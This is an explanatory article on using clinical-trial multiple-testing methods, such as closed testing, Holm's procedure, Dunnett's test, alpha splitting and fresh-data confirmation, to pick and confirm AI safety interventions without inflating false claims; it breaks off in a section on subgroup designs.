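# Choosing a Safety Intervention on Early Proxy Evaluations and Confirming It: Closed Testing, Alpha Splitting and Combination Tests

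## Why does choosing the best-looking intervention produce false claims?

An AI developer who wants a safer model usually has several changes to try, such as a new training method, a filter on the model's outputs or a different standing instruction. Each change is an intervention, or candidate, and the developer compares it with a baseline, the same model without the change. Because careful evaluation takes time and money, the developer gives every candidate a short evaluation, then spends the rest of the budget on the one with the best scores, hoping to reach a defensible claim that it makes the model safer.

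Drug developers face much the same problem when they try several doses of a drug, drop most of them partway through and then ask a regulator to accept that the remaining dose works. Clinical trial statisticians have for years used methods that keep false claims under a stated limit. Closed testing and alpha splitting set a stricter standard of proof when there are several candidates, and combination tests merge results from before and after the choice. Applying these methods to AI safety evaluations is largely a proposal, based more on the similarity between the two problems than on experience.

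Every evaluation score combines a real effect with chance, which comes from the particular prompts in the test, the answers the model happened to produce, and how the graders marked them. Choosing the intervention with the highest score therefore selects for luck as well as effect. If three candidates all do nothing, and the three comparisons are independent, the best of them will still look better than the baseline seven times in eight.

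The developer collects data in two stages, one before choosing an intervention and one after. The first stage may rely on a proxy, a quick or inexpensive measurement such as an automatic grader's score on a few hundred prompts. The final claim rests on the confirmatory outcome, which might be the rate of harmful behavior in a long evaluation that people review by hand. Some clinical trials also use different outcomes at the two stages. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Bratton, Parmar and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of STAMPEDE, a large prostate cancer trial that dropped weak treatments based on failure-free survival but judged the remaining ones on overall survival. Trials often have little alternative to using an early outcome. *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* (Friede, Stallard and Parsons, 2020)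 points out that in chronic diseases, a trial may have recruited most or all of its patients before the first of them reaches the primary outcome.

### From one candidate to several

The null hypothesis for a candidate is that it is no better than the baseline on the confirmatory outcome. *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials* (Hampson and Jennison, 2014) defines the true effect of treatment i as θᵢ = μᵢ − μ₀, the treatment's mean outcome minus the control group's, with higher values better. The null hypothesis is then θᵢ ≤ 0, which includes candidates that make the model worse as well as those that change nothing.

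To test it, the analyst divides the measured difference between candidate and baseline by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that difference. The result is a z-score. Suppose the baseline model gives harmful answers to 60 of 500 test prompts and a candidate gives them to 40 of another 500. The difference is 4 percentage points, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and z is about 2.1. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a candidate with no effect would score at least that well by chance, here about 0.018. (It is not the probability that the candidate is useless. That would also depend on how often the things developers try turn out to work.)

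Alpha is the largest probability of a false claim that the design allows. Confirmatory trials often set it at 0.025, one-sided, which means claiming success when z reaches 1.96. If the developer names a single candidate in advance, a useless one passes one time in forty, as intended.

Suppose three candidate interventions are all useless and their tests are independent. Each candidate correctly fails its test with probability 0.975, so all three fail with probability 0.975³, or 0.927. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975³, about 7.3%, which is nearly three times the 2.5% alpha for a single test. With ten useless candidates it would be 22%, and with twenty it would be 40%. This growth matters for automated searches for interventions, such as Anthropic's. The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim among all the hypotheses considered. At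 the looser 5% level that many fields use, it reaches 19% with just four independent tests of true null hypotheses, as Wason, Stecher and Mander (2014) calculate in *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*.

In practice the tests are rarely independent, because the developer measures the baseline once and compares every candidate with it. An error in that measurement shifts all three comparisons in the same direction. If the baseline looks worse than it is, for example, all three candidates look better than they are. The average number of false successes per search is still 3 × 0.025 = 0.075, but they occur together more often, so fewer searches contain any.

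The effect is real but small. For two comparisons at 0.025, Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020), in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, put the familywise error rate at 4.5% with a fully shared control group of equal size, against about 5% with separate control groups. Bratton and colleagues give the formula for any number of treatments, K:

familywise error rate = 1 − Φ_K(z, …, z; C)

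Here z is the cutoff for a single test, and Φ_K is the probability that K correlated normal scores all stay below it. The matrix C holds the correlations between the scores, each equal to A/(A + 1), where A is the number of patients on each treatment for every patient in the control group. With equal groups the correlation is 0.5, and testing three candidates at 0.025 gives about a 6.3% chance of at least one false claim, compared with 7.3% if the tests were independent. STAMPEDE began with five treatments, each with half as many patients as the control group. Bratton and colleagues calculate a maximum familywise error rate of 10.3% for it, compared with 11.9% for five independent tests. But the correlation also makes further false claims more likely once one has occurred, as Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing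 a control group*.

All of these figures assume that every candidate is useless, but the developer does not know that, and A might work even if B and C do not. A method has strong control if it keeps the familywise error rate at or below alpha under every mix of true and false null hypotheses, that is, for every possible set of values θ₁, θ₂, θ₃. Weak control covers only the case in which all the nulls are true, and a procedure can easily have it without having strong control. Suppose the developer first runs an overall test at 0.025 of whether any of the three candidates works and, if it succeeds, tests each candidate separately at 0.025 with no further correction. When all three are useless, the overall test limits the chance of a false claim to 2.5%. But if A works very well, the overall test nearly always succeeds because of A, and B and C are then tested without correction. The chance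 of a false claim about at least one of them is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%, if those tests are independent.

Trial statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. Wason and colleagues found that 49% of 59 multi-arm trials published in four major medical journals in 2012 reported a correction. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* (Lee, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) found an adjusted analysis in 33 of 90 British trials, or 37%. Correcting sets a stricter standard, which discards some treatments that work. Some also object on principle. Nobody corrects across separate trials of separate drugs, so it seems odd to correct because two drugs share a control group. Molloy and colleagues accept that argument for distinct treatments, and Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues hold a similar view. Both groups see a stronger case for correction when a trial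 tests several doses of one drug, because success at any dose would support the claim that the drug works.

A developer who tries three interventions and announces the winner probably needs to correct for multiple testing, even if the interventions differ as much as unrelated drugs do. The argument against correcting for distinct treatments assumes that each one is judged and reported separately. The developer instead makes a single claim, that the search found something that makes the model safer, and any of the three tests could make that claim look true by chance. This is much closer to testing several doses of the same drug. Wason and colleagues also cite Proschan and Waclawiw, who think correction is more necessary when one party stands to benefit from the multiple tests, such as a manufacturer with several treatments in the same trial. A company testing its own interventions also stands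 to benefit.

There is wider agreement that exploratory work needs no stringent correction, because the interventions it selects will be tested again. Problems arise when someone treats an exploratory result as confirmation.

### Candidates A, B and C

In a small example, a developer compares three candidates with one shared baseline at a one-sided alpha of 0.025. To avoid the complications of proxies, the first stage measures the confirmatory outcome itself. The developer picks A, which has the highest score, and compares it with the baseline again on fresh data, meaning evaluation data that influenced neither the design nor the choice of the candidates.

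| Candidate | First-stage z | First-stage p | Second-stage z | Second-stage p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 0.018 | 1.90 | 0.029 |
| B | 1.40 | 0.081 | no second stage | – |
| C | 0.30 | 0.382 | no second stage | – |

A developer who interpreted the first-stage results naively would conclude that A works, because its p-value of 0.018 is below 0.025, and would treat the second stage as a formality.

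But 0.018 is the probability that one useless candidate, named beforehand, would score 2.10 or more. The developer picked A because it scored highest, and the best of three useless candidates reaches 2.10 with probability 1 − (1 − 0.018)³, about 5.3%, if the tests are independent. That is more than twice alpha. The shared baseline lowers the figure slightly, but it stays above alpha. For three treatments and a common control group, *Many-to-one comparisons after safety selection in multi-arm clinical trials* (2017) gives a cutoff of z = 2.35, equivalent to a p-value of 0.0094 on each comparison, and A falls well short of it. The size of A's apparent effect is also suspect, because picking the largest estimate leads on average to an overestimate, as the US FDA warns in its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025).

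The second stage gives a p-value of 0.029, just above the 0.025 threshold. The first result looks like a success but isn't one, and the second narrowly fails. Many people would guess from these two results that A has some effect, and they may well be right. Whether the results justify a claim at the 0.025 level depends on how the developer analyzes the two stages and which parts of that analysis it fixed before the data came in.

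### Seamless trials

In conventional drug development, a phase II trial compares several doses or treatments with a control group, and a separate phase III trial then tests the most promising one using only phase III data. A seamless phase II/III trial joins the two under one protocol, and patients from both phases can count in the final test. Hampson and Jennison illustrate the design with a simplified migraine trial. The first stage has 28 patients on each of five doses and 28 on placebo, and the second adds 140 on the best-looking dose and 140 on placebo. The main attraction is economy. About half of phase III trials fail, at substantial cost, according to *Designing multi‐arm multi‐stage clinical trials* (2015), and the choice of what to take into them is often unreliable because early trials tend to study different patients and measure different endpoints. A seamless trial can compare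 the candidates under conditions close to those of the final test, with one shared control group, and reuse the early data on the chosen treatment. However, the sponsor has to plan the whole trial in advance. It also usually needs special statistical methods because, as FDA notes, conventional analysis of a trial that adapts to its own results usually raises the rate of false claims.

Trials on patients are an analogy for tests on AI models, but the parts match fairly well. Treatments correspond to interventions, such as a filter and a training method; doses to strengths of one intervention, such as several thresholds for the same filter; and patient subgroups to uses of a model, such as casual chat and long programming tasks. *A gated group sequential design for seamless Phase II/III trial* (2023) describes a lung cancer treatment that helps patients whose tumors are sensitive to platinum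 drugs much more than it may help the rest, so the trial starts with everyone and can narrow to the sensitive group later. A developer whose filter clearly helps in chat, and may or may not help in programming, could narrow the claim in the same way. A proxy can also be used to choose the subgroup. *A Seamless Hybrid Phase II/III Design With Bayesian Interim Subgroup Selection* (2025) picks the patient group on deaths within one year and then tests overall survival. Friede and colleagues use the same notation for selecting treatments and selecting subgroups, with one null hypothesis for each treatment or subgroup, so the warning about multiple candidates also applies to multiple uses. A developer who tries one useless filter on ten separate kinds of task, with a separate baseline measurement for each, and reports whichever kind passes at 0.025 has the same 22% chance of a false claim as one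 who tries ten useless filters with independent tests.

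## When is one test on fresh data enough?

The simplest valid design is to choose one candidate by any method, then test it against the baseline on fresh data at the full alpha of 0.025. The final test uses no data from the first stage, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of candidates.

The discarded candidates cost nothing because they never get a chance to pass the test that counts. Let J be the candidate the developer chooses, and let pⱼ be the p-value that candidate j would get from the fresh data. Suppose j is useless. The fresh data are independent of everything that went into the choice, so

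P(pⱼ ≤ α | J = j) = P(pⱼ ≤ α) ≤ α

The equality holds because learning that the developer chose j reveals nothing about how the fresh data will turn out. The inequality is what it means for a p-value to be valid. Adding up over all the useless candidates the developer might have chosen gives

P(false claim) = Σ P(J = j) · P(pⱼ ≤ α | J = j) ≤ α · P(J is useless) ≤ α

The proof does not depend on the number of candidates. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) gives a general version of it and traces the practice back to at least 1975. The proof also doesn't require the developer to choose by a fixed rule. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022) calls the selection step "completely unconstrained" as long as it stays independent of the second part of the data. The developer can read transcripts, drop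 a candidate because it is slow, or follow a hunch.

A simulation in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials* (Gao, Ye and Zhao, 2026) estimates that sum. The simulated trial picks the best-looking of five treatments and retests it on new patients at an alpha of 0.05. One treatment works, three do nothing and one is slightly harmful. The trial picked one of the three that do nothing in 8.8% of runs, and the retest wrongly passed it in 4.9% of those runs. Since the trial usually picked the treatment that works, false claims occurred in about 0.5% of all runs.

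The proof can fail in two places. The equality fails if some of the confirmatory prompts had already shaped the filter under test. The inequality fails if the p-value is wrong, which fresh data can't fix. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, finds that ordinary tests on an AI grader's raw scores inflate false positives, sometimes most of all when the grader agrees almost perfectly with people. Arawjo suggests having people label a subset of the answers and using those labels to correct for the grader's bias.

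Candidate A's second-stage z of 1.90 misses the 1.96 cutoff, so under this design the developer cannot claim that A makes the model safer. The second-stage estimate at least avoids the upward bias from picking the highest score. If A's true effect equaled that estimate, another test of the same size would pass only 48% of the time, and a 90% chance of passing would require about 2.9 times as much data. But a useless candidate that gets two independent tests at 0.025 passes at least one of them 4.9% of the time, so a developer who wants two tries has to divide alpha between them beforehand.

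### Claims that need more

The proof covers one claim about one candidate. If several candidates go forward, the developer has to correct for the number that go forward, but not for the number originally tried. The simplest correction divides alpha equally, so three candidates are each tested at 0.025/3, or 0.0083, and need a z of 2.39. In a second example by Gao and colleagues, two of the five treatments continue. At their alpha of 0.05, the better of the two needs a z of 1.92, where a single treatment would need 1.64. The three dropped treatments don't affect the 1.92 threshold.

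A developer who ranks the candidates before seeing any fresh data can test more than one without splitting alpha. Goeman and Solari point out that a plain split-sample test stops once everything selected has passed, when it could go on to test other candidates. The developer could instead write down an order, say A then B then C, and test each at the full 0.025, moving to the next only if the previous one passes. A false claim can then occur only if the first useless candidate on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most alpha. But if A fails, B gets no formal test, however good its results.

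When a developer tests several outcomes, the alpha available for each test depends on what the developer will claim. Suppose a filter should reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. If the developer will announce success when either improves, there are two chances of a false claim, and alpha has to cover both. If success requires both, each test can use the full alpha. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (Westphal, Zapf and Brannath, 2019) takes this approach for medical tests that must be good at detecting disease and at clearing healthy people. A claim that both outcomes improved is false if the filter is no better than the baseline on at least one of them, and the filter passes the test on that outcome with probability at most alpha. Requiring both tests to succeed reduces power, the probability of detecting a real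 effect. Two independent tests with 90% power each will both succeed only 81% of the time. If the developer makes separate claims about chat and programming, alpha again has to cover both.

If the developer also wants A's first-stage z of 2.10 to count as evidence, they need a combination test or something similar, because the plain fresh-data test discards it. In the one-winner simulation by Gao and colleagues, the fresh-data test detected the working treatment in 55% of the runs that selected it, against 68% for a closed combination test that used both stages. In *Data splitting with e-values*, Vovk cites an older, more favorable calculation by the statistician Cox, who found data splitting about 80% efficient in an idealized example. Vovk considers the random split a more serious problem than the lost efficiency, since two people who split the same data differently can reach very different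 answers. A developer who can generate new evaluation data after making the choice avoids that problem.

### How many tasks the final test takes

Suppose the baseline fails on 10% of tasks, and the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting a candidate that fails on 7%. If each model gets its own random set of tasks, the usual approximation for the number of tasks per model is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

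where p₀ and p₁ are the two failure rates, z_α is the cutoff for the test, and z_β is 1.28 for 90% power. At an alpha of 0.025 this is 10.51 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,811 tasks for each model and 3,622 model runs in all. The squared difference in the denominator makes small improvements expensive to confirm. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8.5% takes about 7,835 tasks per model.

If three candidates go forward, each tested at 0.025/3, z_α rises to 2.39 and n rises to about 2,328 per model, 29% more than with one candidate. With the baseline there are four models to run, so the total is about 9,300 runs. Using the exact cutoff of 2.35 for three comparisons with a shared baseline reduces n slightly, to about 2,270 per model.

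Running both models on the same tasks can reduce these numbers a lot. Some tasks are hard for any version of the model, and Arawjo recommends comparisons within each item because they cancel that shared noise. Only the tasks on which the two models differ tell the developer which is better. Let b be the share of tasks that only the baseline fails and c the share that only the candidate fails. The improvement is b − c, and the required number of tasks becomes

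n = (z_α + z_β)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The failure rates are 10% and 7% in every row below, and only the overlap changes.

| Both models fail | Only the baseline fails | Only the candidate fails | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 9.3% | 6.3% | 1,811 |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 807 |
| 7% | 3% | 0% | 340 |

In the first row, the two models' failures are unrelated, so pairing saves no model runs, although it halves the number of distinct tasks someone has to write. In the last row, the candidate fixes some of the baseline's failures and adds none, which is the best case for pairing, though the approximation is also least accurate there. Most filters and training changes probably fall between these rows, since they leave much of the model's behavior unchanged. The developer can estimate the overlap from the first stage without invalidating the final test, because the sample size is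 set before the fresh data arrive. A bad estimate reduces power but doesn't make false claims more likely.

### When the candidate never fails

Some failures are so rare that the candidate may show none. The usual z-test then doesn't work, because it divides by the estimated standard error, which is zero when there are no errors. Westphal and colleagues describe this problem for diagnostic models and avoid it by adding two imaginary observations, one correct and one wrong. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, find the same problem with a resampling method and suggest switching to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution.

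With zero failures, that bound is easy to calculate by hand. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". After 300 trials with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 97.5% confidence, which matches a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the bound is about 3.7/n.

A test with no failures is weak evidence that a candidate improves safety if the baseline also rarely fails. If the baseline's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a candidate that changes nothing has a 61% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the candidate's rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, and a comparison with the baseline also has to allow for uncertainty about the baseline's rate.

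The rule also needs fresh data. Suppose twenty candidates each fail on 3% of tasks, and the developer tests each one on a separate set of 100 tasks. The chance that at least one candidate has no failures is 62%, and for that candidate the rule would put the failure rate just below its true value. If the developer then tests the chosen candidate on another 100 fresh tasks, the chance that it has no failures is only about 5%.

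### Taking several candidates to the final test

Committing to one candidate is risky when the first stage is noisy, because that stage may select the wrong candidate, even if the final test is sound. The closest evidence on this tradeoff comes from medical prediction models. *Evaluation of multiple prediction models* (Westphal and Brannath, 2020) argues for taking several models to the test set and correcting for multiple comparisons, rather than following the standard advice to take only the best one.

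Their correction, known as maxT, gives each model a score equal to its measured accuracy minus the required threshold, divided by the standard error of that accuracy. The cutoff is the value that the largest score would exceed with probability alpha if every model's true accuracy equaled the threshold. It depends on how often the models get the same cases right. If the models agree on nearly every case, the cutoff is close to the one for a single test, so adding a near-copy of a good model barely raises it.

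A simulation study tested the idea by running the whole process 5,000 times for each combination of settings. Each run trained 100 versions of a penalized logistic regression on 200 or 400 cases, ranked them by cross-validation, and sent some of them to a final test on 100 to 800 new cases. The study compared sending only the top model, every model within one standard error of the top, the best ten, and all 100. The one-standard-error rule typically sent about eight. It beat the top-model rule throughout, raising the chance of a successful evaluation by up to 10%, and the model it finally picked was slightly better on average. Sending all 100 usually did worse than sending one. With fewer than 200 test cases, the rate of false success could reach 10% instead of the intended limit of 5%, because the correction relies on a normal approximation. The single-model test had a milder form of the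 same problem.

One of their real examples shows how testing several models can help. They trained models to detect abnormal fetal heart recordings on the earliest 1,594 recordings in a dataset, then tested eight of them on the last 532. The model that ranked first in cross-validation, with 93.5% accuracy, came last of the eight on the new recordings, with 72.9%. The best model reached 79.5%, or 78.7% after correcting for its selection as the best of the eight. None could be shown to beat the 80% target, so the evaluation failed either way, but a team that had committed to the top model from cross-validation would have been left with the worst of the eight.

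Westphal and colleagues later ran 120,000 simulated evaluations in which a model had to reach a threshold on two outcomes at once. Taking several models forward raised power by up to 30%, and false claims stayed within the 2.5% limit. In one example with 200 test cases, the expected quality of the final model peaked when 30 models were taken forward, but 15 did practically as well. Having more than one model pass can also be useful. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021), 25 risk models were tested on 190 people and four passed, so the researchers could choose the simplest.

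These results probably overstate the benefit of taking several candidates forward in AI safety. Once doctors have labeled a set of scans, running another prediction model on them takes little extra work, but each additional safety intervention has to generate its own answers, and someone has to grade them. Suppose that only one of three candidates works, cutting failures from 10% to 7%, and that the developer tests on unpaired tasks. With 1,811 tasks per model, taking all three forward detects the good one about 80% of the time. Taking one forward detects it 90% of the time if the developer picked correctly. If the total number of runs isn't limited, taking three is therefore better unless the first stage picks correctly at least 89% of the time. If the developer can do only 3,622 runs in total, splitting them equally among the three candidates and the baseline cuts the chance of detection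 to 46%. Taking one forward is then better if the first stage picks correctly more than about 51% of the time, compared with 33% for picking at random.

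## How do closed testing and alpha splitting limit false claims?

A developer who wants to see the scores of several candidates before deciding which to claim can give each one an equal share of alpha. This keeps the familywise error rate within its limit but often requires more evidence than necessary. Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, gives the same protection and can allow more claims.

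The method tests sets of candidates as well as single ones. An intersection hypothesis is the claim that no candidate in a given set is better than the baseline, so it is false if even one of them is. Three candidates form seven sets, counting each single candidate as a set. The table below gives first-stage p-values for all seven, using two tests explained later in this section.

| Set | Intersection hypothesis | Bonferroni p | Dunnett p |
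|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None of the three works | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| A, B | Neither A nor B works | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| A, C | Neither A nor C works | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| B, C | Neither B nor C works | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| A | A does not work | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| B | B does not work | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| C | C does not work | 0.382 | 0.382 |

To claim that A works, the developer must reject all four intersection hypotheses that include A, each at an alpha of 0.025. The larger sets allow for the different ways luck could have favored A. For example, if B works but A and C are useless, testing the set {A, C} limits the chance that a lucky score for either one leads to a false claim.

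This rule gives strong control of the familywise error rate, and the proof is short. Let T be the set of all candidates that are in fact useless, and let H_T be the intersection hypothesis for that set, which is true. Suppose the developer falsely claims that some candidate in T works. They must have rejected every intersection hypothesis that includes this candidate, and H_T is one of them. Therefore

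P(at least one false claim) ≤ P(rejecting H_T) ≤ α

The second inequality holds because the developer tests H_T at level alpha. If no candidate is useless, no false claim is possible. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that the proof only needs the test of H_T to be valid. But the developer doesn't know which candidates are useless, so in practice every set needs a valid test.

The overall test followed by uncorrected tests, described earlier, lacks strong control because it omits the tests for pairs of interventions. When only A works, the developer never tests H_T, the hypothesis that neither B nor C works. Adding that test lowers the chance of a false claim from 4.9% to at most 2.5%.

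*Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (Goeman, Hemerik and Solari, 2019) credits Sonnemann with showing that closed testing is necessary as well as sufficient for controlling the familywise error rate. Any method that controls this rate either is a form of closed testing or can be improved on by one that allows all the same claims and sometimes more. This leaves the developer to choose which test to use for each intersection.

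### Testing an intersection

Bonferroni's test compares the smallest p-value in a set of m candidates with α/m. If all m are useless, each has at most an α/m chance of a p-value that small, so the chance that any of them has one is at most α. This bound holds however the scores are correlated. Multiplying the smallest p-value by m gives a p-value for the whole set. For A, B and C, it is 3 × 0.0179, or 0.054.

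Simes's test uses the other p-values too. It orders them from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with iα/m. With three candidates the cutoffs are 0.0083, 0.0167 and 0.025, and one p-value at or below its cutoff is enough to reject the intersection. If the p-values are 0.020, 0.022 and 0.024, Bonferroni's test cannot reject the intersection of all three, so the developer can claim nothing. Simes's test rejects it because the largest p-value is below 0.025. It rejects every smaller intersection for the same reason, so the developer can claim that all three candidates work. Simes's original test covered only the overall hypothesis, and Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, used closed testing to extend it to individual claims.

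The extra power requires an assumption about correlation. Hochberg's procedure is a simpler relative of Hommel's that uses similar cutoffs. According to FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), it controls the error rate when tests are independent and usually when they are positively correlated, but fails for some negative correlations. Tests that compare several candidates with the same baseline are positively correlated, but tests of two outcomes for one candidate might not be. For example, if a developer counts harmful answers and refusals on the same prompts, a refusal cannot also be a harmful answer, so a lucky result on one outcome tends to go with an unlucky result on the other.

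Dunnett's test uses the correlation between candidates' scores that comes from sharing a baseline. It calculates the probability that the best of m useless candidates would reach the observed score, given that correlation. With equal numbers of answers from every model, the cutoffs at an alpha of 0.025 are z = 2.35 for a set of three, 2.21 for a pair and 1.96 for a single candidate, compared with 2.39, 2.24 and 1.96 for Bonferroni. The gain is modest and depends on the scores being close to normally distributed and the correlation being known.

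If every model runs on the same tasks, the correlation also depends on which tasks are hard for the models, so the developer can't calculate it from the sample sizes. Bonferroni's test is still valid, but the developer can instead estimate the distribution of the best score by shuffling the labels that show which model gave which answer. The FDA notes that such resampling methods gain power as the correlation rises, but usually need large samples and rely on assumptions that are hard to check. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) states that the shuffling must be valid for the set of candidates under test, even when candidates outside that set work.

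Developers can also mix the tests. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design* (Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Posch, 2025) uses Bonferroni's test where the correlations between test statistics are unknown, a Dunnett-type test where they are known, and a combination of the two where only some are known. For example, group sizes determine the correlation between the statistics for two doses on the same outcome, but not that between the statistics for two different outcomes.

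A's adjusted p-value is the largest p-value among the four intersections that include it. With Bonferroni's test this is 0.054, more than twice the 0.025 alpha, so the developer cannot claim on first-stage data alone that A works. A passes only the test of A by itself, which is the naive analysis. Simes's test gives the same result as Bonferroni's here, because B's p-value of 0.081 is far above its cutoff of 0.0167. Dunnett's test gives 0.046, which is also too high. But at an alpha of 0.05, A would pass with Dunnett's test and fail with Bonferroni's, so the developer has to choose the test before seeing the scores. To include the second stage, they would need to replace the p-values in the table with ones that combine both stages.

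### Holm's shortcut

Holm's procedure leads to the same claims as closed testing with Bonferroni's test, without listing the intersections. For three candidates, the developer orders the p-values as p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃, then compares p₁ with α/3, p₂ with α/2 and p₃ with α. They stop at the first failure and claim only the candidates that passed before it.

The best candidate's p-value, p₁, is the smallest in every set that includes it. The strictest cutoff among those sets is α/3, for the set of all three candidates. If p₁ meets that cutoff, the developer can reject every set that includes the best candidate. If it doesn't, the developer can't claim anything, because every candidate belongs to the set of all three and that set can't be rejected.

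If the best candidate passes, the developer has already rejected every set that includes it. To test the second-best, they need to check only the sets that leave out the best. The strictest remaining cutoff is α/2, for the pair of second-best and worst. If the second-best passes, the only set left to check is the worst candidate alone, at the full α. Hemerik proves the general case by repeating this argument one candidate at a time.

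Suppose three candidates have p-values of 0.006, 0.012 and 0.020. An equal split tests each at 0.0083, so only the first passes. Holm's procedure compares them in turn with 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025, and all three pass. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing at the full 0.025 has about an 80% chance at 0.0083 and an 84% chance at 0.0125. Holm's procedure can therefore be worthwhile, and it needs no more assumptions or data than the equal split.

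Compared with an equal split, Holm's procedure makes claims easier only for the runners-up. The best candidate still faces a cutoff of α/3, so the procedure doesn't help a developer who cares only about claiming the winner. It helps a developer who wants a choice of proven interventions, perhaps because the one with the best scores is slow or expensive to run. Dunnett's test has a similar shortcut, which compares the ordered z-scores with 2.35, 2.21 and 1.96, and it also makes the winner's cutoff slightly easier to meet.

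### Unequal shares of alpha

A developer who has reason to expect more from one candidate can give it a larger share of α. In a weighted Bonferroni test, each candidate j has a weight w_j, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The developer rejects the intersection if p_j ≤ w_jα for at least one candidate. The probability of a false rejection is at most α because the shares add up to at most α. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give A a cutoff of 0.015 and give B and C 0.005 each. FDA suggests basing the weights on the importance of each claim and its chance of success.

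If the tests are independent or positively correlated, the shares can add up to slightly more than alpha. FDA describes a scheme that chooses them so that

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃) = 1 − α

For three equal shares, this raises each cutoff only slightly, from 0.00833 to 0.00840, and the scheme may allow too many false claims when tests are negatively correlated.

The weights must not depend on the scores being tested. A's first-stage p-value of 0.018 would be significant if A had at least 72% of alpha. A developer could legitimately claim that A works if they had assigned it that weight in advance, based on earlier experiments, but assigning it after seeing the scores would be close to repeating the naive analysis.

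The fixed order described earlier is the extreme case of unequal weights, in which A starts with all of alpha and B and C start with none. A fallback procedure instead reserves some alpha for B and C in case A fails. Suppose A starts with 0.015 and B and C with 0.005 each. If A passes, its 0.015 goes to B, which then has a cutoff of 0.020, and if B passes too, C gets the full 0.025. If A fails, the developer still tests B at 0.005, so a p-value of 0.001 would be enough for a claim. The drawback is that A faces a stricter test. A 90% chance of passing at 0.025 would fall to about 86% at 0.015, which seems acceptable unless the developer is very confident in A.

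### Passing alpha on

The fallback procedure moves alpha in one direction only. If A fails and C passes, C's alpha goes unused, although closed testing would allow A to be tested again at a higher cutoff. Graphical procedures let the developer specify where alpha goes after each success. Each hypothesis is a point on a graph with a starting share of alpha, and arrows show what fraction of that share goes to each of the other hypotheses.

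Le, Yi and He (2026), in *graphMTP*, give the updating rules. Let αᵢ be the current share of hypothesis i and gᵢⱼ the fraction that passes from i to j if i is rejected. After rejecting hypothesis r, the developer removes it from the graph and updates everything that remains:

αⱼ′ = αⱼ + αᵣgᵣⱼ

gᵢⱼ′ = (gᵢⱼ + gᵢᵣgᵣⱼ) / (1 − gᵢᵣgᵣᵢ)

The second formula redirects arrows that used to pass through r. (If its denominator is zero, the new fraction is set to zero.) For three candidates, Holm's procedure is the graph in which each starts with α/3 and, if it succeeds, passes half of its alpha to each of the others. After one success, each remaining candidate has α/3 + α/6 = α/2. The fraction each would pass to the other becomes (1/2 + 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 1, so after a second success the last candidate has the full α.

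A developer can use the same alpha twice without raising the familywise error rate above its limit, because alpha moves to another test only after a success. If that success was real, no false claim has been made and the full alpha is still available. If it was false, the familywise error has already occurred, and further false claims don't count again.

Le and colleagues turn this into a proof. Just before the first false claim, all the claims so far are correct, so every useless candidate is still in the graph. A candidate's share never shrinks when others leave, so each useless candidate has at most the share it would have if only the useless ones remained. Those shares add up to at most α, so the probability of a first false claim is at most α. The proof requires that shares never shrink, so a developer using weights that don't come from a graph of this kind has to check that condition.

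Mehta and colleagues use a schizophrenia trial to show how a graph can reflect priorities. The trial compares two doses of a drug with a control on two outcomes, total symptoms and negative symptoms such as social withdrawal. Total symptoms matter more, so each dose's test on total symptoms starts with half of alpha, and the tests on negative symptoms start with none. Suppose alpha is 0.025 and the high dose passes its test on total symptoms at 0.0125. Half of that 0.0125 goes to the high dose's test on negative symptoms, giving it 0.00625, and the other half raises the low dose's test on total symptoms to 0.01875. If the high dose also passes on negative symptoms, the low dose's test on total symptoms gets the full 0.025.

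A developer comparing two strengths of a filter could use the same graph, with harmful answers as the main outcome and refusals of harmless requests as the secondary one. The four hypotheses form 15 intersections with 32 weights in total, which would be tedious to specify without a graph. The graph produces them all from four starting shares and a few arrows.

### Claims about everyone or one subgroup

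Alpha splitting can also cover a claim about a subgroup that nobody has identified when the trial begins. *The Cross-Validated Adaptive Signature Design* (Freidlin, Jiang and Simon, 2010) describes a method that Freidlin and Simon proposed in 2005 for cancer drugs that help only some patients. The method is for trials in which researchers suspect that gene activity predicts who will benefit but don't yet know which genes matter.

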